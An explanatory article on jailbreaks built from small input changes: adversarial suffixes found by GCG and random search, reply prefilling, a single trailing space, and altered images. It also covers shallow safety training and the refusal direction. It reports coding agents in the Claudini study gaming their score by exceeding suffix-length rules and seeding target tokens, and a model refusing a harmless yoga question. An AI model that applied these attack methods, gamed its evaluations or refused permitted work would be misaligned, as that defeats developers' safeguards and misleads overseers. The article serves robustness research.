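# Jailbreaks from small changes to the input, and whether a provable defence can cover them

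## What is a jailbreak made by a small change to the input?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot give help its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are pieces of writing, such as a role-play or a cover story. In another kind, the attacker keeps the harmful request and makes a small change to the input, either by adding a short string after the request, often one that reads as gibberish, or by altering the pixels of an attached picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Usually a search algorithm finds the change. Researchers have known since 2013 that image classifiers fail under changes like these, and since 2023 that chat models do too. Because the size of the change can be measured, one can at least look for a proof that no change below a certain size will work.

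### What a chat model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ after the sequence $x_1$ to $x_n$. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is a product:

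$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Every factor depends on the full prompt, so a change anywhere in the prompt can alter the reply from its first word. If the first words differ, the model then generates the rest of the reply conditioned on those different words.

Chat works the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, the application joins all the messages into one token sequence and inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking. In one example, the developer tells the model to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives the pirate instruction, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it continues from there. Without that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead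 of answering it. In an ordinary chat interface, the user writes only the middle of the sequence and can't change the instructions before it or the marker after it.

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further, and *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods most common at the time. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and the developers train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Both methods teach refusal when the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, and that part of the training is called safety fine-tuning. It adjusts the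 model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the model is likely to respond to a harmful request with the opening words of a refusal rather than those of a helpful answer. The model still gives every token some probability, however, and, as Zou and colleagues point out, the underlying model can still generate the harmful content.

### From misread pictures to chat models

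The weakness first turned up in image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture $x$ that a network $f$ labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their own choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that } f(x+r) = l$$

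They could solve this only approximately, but they found a nearly invisible change for every picture they tried. The classifier AlexNet labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich", though the pictures differed from the originals by an average of only 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise does far less damage. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right 51 percent of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right after chosen changes about a sixteenth as large. Networks trained on different data often mislabelled the same altered pictures.

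Szegedy and colleagues called these pictures adversarial examples. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted change to a real one to get a wrong output.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If every value changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the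 sum grows by about 1,050 times the average weight magnitude, though no single value changes enough to see. Random changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it, and a change of 0.007 per value did alter the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a picture.

Researchers have still not found a general solution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes adversarial examples as an unsolved problem and treats jailbreaks as the form this problem takes in language models.

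That link dates from 2023, when Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, whether chat models stay harmless when someone searches for the worst possible input. In their first tests, on text, they let two existing search methods edit up to 30 tokens of a conversation, and counted a success when the model produced a chosen toxic word or phrase. The stronger method, ARCA, succeeded up to 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but at most 8 percent of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model tuned to avoid such output. Part of the difficulty was that the attacker's text had to work across a marker in the chat template that the attacker could not edit.

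Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. They tried up to a million token sequences by brute force, noted which ones made GPT-2 produce a very rare next token, and then tested whether the attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11 percent of these cases, and 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens, so the attacks' low success rate on Vicuna was not evidence that the model was safe.

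Models that accept images can be jailbroken by changes to the pixels. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the pixels until the reply began with the toxic text they wanted, and this worked every time on all four models they tested. They started from images of random noise, so the result shows how easily pixels can steer a model rather than how well an attack can be hidden. Qi and colleagues started from an ordinary photograph of a panda and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255. They chose the changes to make a short list of derogatory sentences likely, then paired the picture with 40 harmful requests and read the answers of MiniGPT-4, a model built on Vicuna. For requests about violence and crime, the share of harmful answers rose from 50 percent with the original photograph to 80 percent with the altered one. For disinformation it rose only from 49 to 59 percent. The rates with the original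 photograph show that the model's refusals were already unreliable before the attack.

Pictures are easier to attack than text partly because a pixel value can move a little in whichever direction helps, while a token can only be swapped for another token. There are also far more pictures to search. Qi and colleagues count about $10^{362507}$ possible pictures in the space that 32 tokens occupy in MiniGPT-4, against $10^{128}$ possible texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Their text search took roughly 12 times as much computation as their picture search and did less well at the same objective, but they warned that better search methods might close the gap. Carlini and colleagues made a similar conjecture, and Zou and colleagues supported it the same year with a search for suffixes that drew harmful answers from Vicuna on 99 of 100 requests.

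### How to measure a small change

Suppose a user asks "How do I bake a carrot cake?" and attaches a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows the usual measures applied to this input, with each word counted as one token and pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ distance, tokens | positions where the tokens differ | "carrot" becomes "cherry" | 1 |
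| $\ell_0$ distance, characters | positions where the characters differ | "bake" becomes "bale" | 1 |
| Suffix length | tokens added after an unchanged request | "thanks in advance" at the end | 3 |
| $\ell_2$ distance, pixels | square root of the summed squared changes | every value moves by 1/255 | about 1.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance, pixels | the largest change to any single value | every value moves by 1/255 | about 0.004 |

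Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the pixel measures in symbols, for an original $x$ and a changed version $x'$:

$$\|x-x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)^2}, \qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i-x'_i|$$

A limit on one of these distances does little to limit the other. If a single black pixel is turned white, the $\ell_2$ distance is about 1.7, close to the figure in the table, but the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1 rather than 0.004.

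In text, changing one character can split a word into several new tokens, so a one-character edit may be a three-token edit. The $\ell_0$ distance counts the positions that differ, so inserting a word at the front shifts everything after it and counts as a large change. A limit on suffix length doesn't restrict which tokens are added, but it guarantees that the original request remains word for word.

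None of these numbers measures meaning. *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions that becomes a baking question when one word changes. The two requests are at an $\ell_0$ distance of 1, but a model should answer them quite differently.

### Rewritten requests and hidden instructions

Most jailbreaks that people write by hand are not small changes in any of these senses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists role-play, instructions never to refuse, encodings such as base64, and translation into a less common language. Translating the carrot cake question into Welsh changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. Other attacks use a second language model to propose and refine the wording, or spread over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues set aside handwritten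 and model-written jailbreaks and study those found by an optimiser, because these can be stated and analysed mathematically. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out a large share of the jailbreaks that people use.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user. For example, an assistant that reads someone's email might open a message with a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, and obey it. Carlini and colleagues note that a user who attacks a chatbot doesn't need stealth, whereas an outsider may have to keep the text inconspicuous. Both kinds of attacker can use the same search methods.

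The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in documents or web pages, and "direct prompt injection" for a user's instructions that compete with the developer's. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier NIST report had wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" meant to get around restrictions on a model's output.

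### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, or white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. At the second level, the attacker can send any input and gets back the model's scores or probabilities for the possible tokens. At the third, the attacker gets back only the finished text. Attacks at the second and third levels are called black-box attacks.

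Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power at every level, reasoning that a defence breakable in a day on a cluster of graphics chips does not make attacks infeasible the way good encryption does.

Keeping a model's weights secret gives only partial protection, because attacks made on one model can transfer to another. Qi and colleagues made an adversarial picture on MiniGPT-4 and tested it on LLaVA. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic outputs, the share of LLaVA's outputs with toxic features rose from 9 to 18 percent. A picture made on LLaVA itself raised the share to 52 percent, so the transferred attack was much weaker, but it required no access to LLaVA's weights.

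### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Worst-case robustness, as Chen and colleagues use the term, depends on whether any successful attack exists within a stated set of changes, even one that nobody has found. Researchers can't try every change in such a set, but they can bound worst-case robustness from above and below. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of length 20.

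Suppose an attacker may add any suffix of up to 20 tokens to each of 100 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 90 of them, the upper bound on the number of safe requests is 10. If a proof covers 5, the lower bound is 5, so the true number is between 5 and 10. Attacks and proofs also bound the number of token edits the model can withstand on a single request. If an attack succeeds with five edits, the model can withstand at most four. A proof that covers every choice of two edits, called a certificate, shows that the model can withstand at least two. Whether it can withstand three or four is unknown until someone finds a better attack or proof.

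Testing a classifier with a weak attack can give an upper bound on its robustness that is correct but too high to be useful. Defensive distillation, an early method of hardening image classifiers, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, which showed only that robustness was at most 99.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then designed three stronger attacks, and against the same defence each found an adversarial example for every image they tried. A valid proof of robustness also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but Carlini and Wagner noted that proofs were much harder to obtain and that every attempt up to then had relied on approximations.

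A defence with a poor worst-case figure can still be useful. Chen and colleagues reduced that figure to roughly zero for most of the defences they attacked with full access. They still described these defences as the most practical ones available, because real attackers usually know less about the model and the defence.

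## How does an attacker find a change that works?

An attacker who has a model's weights can build an adversarial suffix by swapping one token at a time, choosing swaps that make the model more likely to agree to the request. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and then runs automatically.

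### Aiming for the first words of the reply

Suppose the request is "Tell me how to [harmful task]". The attacker chooses a target opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is how to [harmful task]", and uses the model's own probabilities to measure how far it is from producing those words:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the full prompt, including the chat template, the request and the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$ tokens of the target opening. This number, called the loss, is 0 if the model is certain to begin with the target and 5 if the probability of doing so is about 0.7 percent. The attacker may change only the suffix tokens, and looks for ones that make the loss as small as possible.

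An attacker can aim for an agreeing opening instead of a complete harmful answer, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to help. Zou and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the opening. Many different answers would serve the attacker, so there is no point in insisting on one exact text, which the model may be unlikely to write anyway. A full answer also fits only one request, while an agreeing opening can be adapted to any. Carlini and colleagues explain that targeting the opening also saves computation, because the attacker knows its text in advance and can get the probability of every token in it from a single run of the model.

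But the target shouldn't be too short. If the attacker aims only for the word "Sure", the search may find a suffix that instructs the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues therefore use an opening that repeats the request.

### Choosing which token to swap

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single-token swaps. Testing them all would take 640,000 runs of the model at every step of the search, so GCG uses the gradient to choose a smaller set to test.

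The model receives each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that token's place. No real input has values between 0 and 1, but the formula for the loss accepts them, so one can compute how the loss would change if a little of some other token were mixed in. Call this gradient $g$, with one entry per token. If a position now holds token $u$, the predicted effect of replacing it with token $v$ is

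$$\mathcal{L}(v) - \mathcal{L}(u) \approx g_v - g_u$$

One gradient computation gives this prediction for every token at every position. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, for a total of 5,120 possible swaps.

The predictions can be badly wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a bigger change than that. So GCG draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each altered prompt and computes the exact loss. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts the next step from there.

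This example uses invented numbers for one position and four candidate tokens. The current loss is 5.0, and the shortlist holds three tokens.

| Candidate | Predicted change in loss | On the shortlist | Exact loss after the swap | Probability of the target opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | yes | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| B | −1.5 | yes | 3.6 | 2.7% |
| C | −0.9 | yes | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| D | +0.4 | no | 3.0 | 5.0% |

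An attacker who relied only on the gradient would choose A and end up with a worse suffix than before. With the exact test, the attacker picks B, which makes the agreeing opening about four times as likely. The search can still miss good suffixes. D would have been better than B, but GCG never tests it because its predicted effect was poor.

The gradient only supplies the shortlist, so a rough substitute may be good enough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of the attack that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state instead of computing it, and leaves the exact test unchanged.

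Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, while a vocabulary of this size allows about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. A search of so few would be unlikely to succeed if working suffixes were very rare, even with the gradient to guide it.

### What GCG achieved in 2023

GCG is a small modification of an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position at each step and tests all its candidate changes there. GCG tests the same number of changes but spreads them across all positions. The difference mattered most on the hardest task, making a model output an exact harmful string. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt for 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with more safety training, GCG succeeded for 57 and AutoPrompt for 3.

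Getting any harmful answer to a request was easier. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests and AutoPrompt on 95. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 56 and AutoPrompt on 45.

Zou and colleagues also searched for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. They looked for a single suffix that made the total loss over 25 requests small, adding each request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, the suffix worked 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 84 percent on Llama-2. Oddly, the Llama-2 figure is well above the 56 percent for suffixes fitted to a single request.

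Some of the suffixes are partly readable. One contained an instruction to restate the first sentence beginning with "Sure", which is close to what the attacker wanted, even though the search had started from an arbitrary string. Others had no obvious meaning.

### When a suffix works on another model

Zou and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes transfer to closed models. They generated suffixes on two open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests. In the last column of the table, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

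| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude-1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude-2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues summarise the OpenAI results as "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the attacks worked much more often on GPT-3.5. They suspected that this was because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. That makes Vicuna a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and earlier research on images had found that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. They also saw signs of overfitting. During a long search, the loss on the open models kept falling, but success on the commercial models rose for the first half of the run and then declined.

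Later work found that transfer was much less reliable. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but found little transfer to GPT-4. GCG suffixes also failed to transfer to Llama 2 and Gemma, which were trained on human preferences, or even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The paper claims only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for such models, not that none exist.

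Newer models show a similar pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took prompt injection suffixes that worked on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The suffixes succeeded roughly 22 to 36 percent of the time within the Qwen family, less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

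In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes transfer and others don't, using four open models. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

Their explanation relies on the refusal direction. When a model reads a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average state for harmless prompts from the average state for harmful ones gives a direction, and earlier research had shown that moving the state along it makes a model refuse. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moved the state the opposite way, and called this the suffix push:

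$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle$$

Here $a$ is the internal state and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal direction. In three of the four models, the push was the best predictor of success. With the other factors at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and about 3 on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, the best predictor was how far the request alone lay along the refusal direction. Similarity of meaning between two requests predicted very little. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

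These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also modified GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at the best setting but fell below 1.4 percent at the strongest settings. The increase fits the explanation, but it is small. Their evidence on transfer between models is more limited. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, but suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 too rarely to analyse.

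*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, suffixes that worked on more requests drew more of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

### Searching without gradients

Some companies let users see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which an attacker can use to search for a working change directly on a closed model. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) started with a 25-token suffix, replaced a few neighbouring tokens at random, and kept the change if it raised the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure". They repeated this for up to 10,000 rounds.

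The attack combined random search with a handwritten template that surrounded the request with rules about how to reply. Each search began from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. With random search added, it succeeded on half, and with the reused suffix as well, it succeeded on all 50. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate rose from 28 percent with the template alone to 96 percent with all three combined.

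The template is much longer than the suffix, so these attacks don't count as small changes under a limit on suffix length. The suffix was still decisive on several models, since the template alone produced no jailbreaks on Llama-2 or Llama-3. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even its top score doesn't guarantee that an answer would be useful to an attacker.

Companies can make this search harder. Identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo returned slightly different probabilities, which made it hard to tell whether a change had helped. Anthropic returned no probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues reused a suffix from GPT-4 along with the template. This worked for 100 percent of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and none to Claude 3 Opus.

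Anthropic's programming interface, however, let users write the beginning of the model's reply, so an attacker could supply the agreeing opening directly, without a search. Combined with the template, this reached a 100 percent success rate on every Claude model tested, although the judge wrongly counted some failures as successes on Claude 2.1.

### A single space

Sometimes adding one character is enough. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered through a mistake in another experiment that a space at the end of the chat template, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, could stop a model from refusing. The share of harmful replies rose from 3 to 100 percent on Vicuna-7B and from 1 to 72 percent on Vicuna-13B, but only from 0 to 3 percent on Llama 3, and Llama 2 was unaffected. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without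 a typical refusal phrase as harmful, which matched their own reading in 74 of 80 cases.

They trace the effect to how software splits text into tokens. Spaces are so common in English that a token usually combines a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is rare. In a sample of web text, lone spaces were most often followed by numbers. After the extra space, many of the models began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, instead of refusing.

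An ordinary user can't type anything after that marker, and Lin and colleagues present the space as a way to study models rather than as a practical attack. They also found a weakness in GCG. When they ran it on Vicuna-7B with a one-token suffix, the best of the tokens it chose most often reached 81 percent, compared with 100 percent for a space. They suspect that the cause was the target opening, "Sure, here is", because a harmful reply can start with a numbered list instead.

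### Searching over pixels

With pictures, the attacker can skip the shortlist and the exact tests, because gradients describe small changes to pixel values well. The usual method, projected gradient descent, shifts every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves any value that has strayed too far back to within $\epsilon$ of the original picture $x_0$:

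$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[x_0-\epsilon,\; x_0+\epsilon]}\big(x - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big)$$

A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. The gradient passes from the language model back through the part that processes images, so the attacker needs the weights of both.

Carlini and colleagues needed at most 500 such steps for each of their attacks. The size of the change they needed to make to the picture depended on the model's design, with an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other three models.

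Qi and colleagues used 5,000 steps to alter their panda photograph, with a loss summed over all 66 of their derogatory sentences. They compare the method to fine-tuning on a handful of examples, except that the attacker adjusts the input instead of the weights. When they removed the limit on pixel changes, the share of harmful answers reached 91 percent for disinformation and 84 percent for violence and crime. Their text search reached 69 percent for disinformation but 24 percent for violence and crime, less than the 50 percent they got with the unaltered photograph.

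Instead of setting a fixed limit, an attacker can make visible changes costly. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \text{average squared pixel change} + c \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

The second term is the loss on a set of harmful sentences, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the attacker weighs success against stealth. On the open model BLIP-2, the attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 33.7 percent with the clean picture to 69.2 percent. The best attack that used a fixed limit reached 64.0 percent. On MiniGPT-4, the share rose from 28.0 to 66.4 percent.

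Mia and Amini's measurements cast doubt on their claim that the changes are imperceptible. Their BLIP-2 picture scored 0.47 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while the picture from an ordinary attack limited to 16/255 scored 0.60.

*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a university news report on this work, describes an altered picture of a stoplight that led a model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. Zimmerman presents the risk mainly as one for small businesses that use small models. The experiments don't support a broader claim, because both models are small, open and already prone to toxic output.

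### AI agents that design the search

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG, and AI agents can now produce better ones. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received 33 published attack methods, their results, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly read the results, wrote a new search algorithm to generate suffixes, and tested it, with little human involvement. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

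One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message safe. Two separate runs, each of about 100 attempts, developed methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5 percent of these, while the best methods from the two runs succeeded on 75 and 80 percent.

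In another experiment, the agents developed methods for making small open models output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can help. The researchers then used these methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. The goal was to make it output the single word "Hacked" instead of doing its task. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best existing method succeeded in 82 percent, even with automatically tuned settings. Forcing one harmless word is easier than drawing out detailed instructions, but the agents had developed the methods without using this model or this task.

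Most of the gains came from recombining known parts. The Claude-designed method that did best on random tokens merges two variants of one published attack and adds a gradient-scaling technique from another attack. Many of the other versions changed only numerical settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as replacing some tokens at random after a number of steps without progress.

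The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier attacks. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on the random-token task was 0.12 with the whole library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it could search the internet in both cases. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up held the agents back, because they could not test an idea until they had built it into a complete attack, and treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

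Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. Late in one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and tried one random seed after another, which improved the score on the training request but not on new ones. An agent built on GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the required output of ten tokens, and put those tokens in the starting suffix. The researchers left that version out of the main comparison.

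All these methods need white-box access, which *Claudini* gives as one reason to expect little serious misuse. It also proposes, as a minimum standard for research on defences, that nobody should believe a claim of robustness until the defence has survived this kind of automated search.

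## Why can a short string undo safety training?

Safety training leaves enough weaknesses for a search like GCG to find one, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Some concern what the training changes, and others concern what happens inside the model as it reads a suffix. Most of them can be true at once. The evidence varies in strength, because in some experiments researchers altered a model and its refusals changed, while in others they only observed a correlation.

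### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

Safety-tuned models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two open chat models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7 percent of its responses with "I am unable".

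Those openings account for much of the models' apparent safety. Qi and colleagues also tested the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests and the Gemma one to 85.4 percent. When each reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give the help, and the base models follow that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

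To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$. Then they gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer, and measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities for token $k$ were:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

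The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical. As an invented example, suppose the next token is either a refusal word or something else. If the chat model gives the refusal word a probability of 99 percent and the base model gives it 20 percent, the divergence is about 1.54. If those probabilities are 3 and 2 percent further into the answer, it is about 0.002. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

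One very unlikely token makes a whole answer very unlikely, even if every token after it is likely. A model can therefore be very unlikely to produce a harmful answer from scratch yet quite likely to finish one that has already begun.

Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example answers don't start on harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful openings to penalise.

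An attacker who can write the start of the reply, which some programming interfaces allow, can exploit this. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when given the first 40. Fine-tuning results also suggest that safety depends on the first few tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent, and it changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6 percent.

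Much newer models have the same weakness. In November 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with harmful acts such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers began each of the model's answers for it with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent of the requests.

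FAR.AI had found much the same in May with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request but complied 99.6 percent of the time when given an opening for its reply. That opening did more than agree to the request, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure how shallow the safety training is. A jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model, which used only the user's message, worked every time.

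Shallow training explains why GCG can target only an agreeing opening and let the model complete the answer, but not how twenty odd-looking tokens in the user's message make that opening likely.

### The refusal direction

The internal state that Ball and colleagues measured in their study of transfer may help explain why a short string can undo safety training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found the refusal direction by taking the difference $r$ between a chat model's average states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, a method called difference in means. They recorded the states at the template tokens just after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but not yet begun to reply. Averaging mostly cancels out differences in topic and wording between individual requests. The method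 yields one candidate direction for each layer and template token, and they kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

They then used it to alter the model. Let $\hat{r}$ be the direction scaled to length 1. To erase it from an internal state $h$, one subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\mathsf T} h)$$

Suppose the state had only two numbers, averaging (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A state of (4, 2) has a component of 4 along $\hat{r}$, and erasing that component leaves (1.6, −1.2). Adding $r$ instead gives (7, 6), which is further towards the harmful side.

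Arditi and colleagues tried both changes on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction at every layer and token reduced refusals and led the models to produce harmful answers. When the researchers instead added the direction at one layer, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

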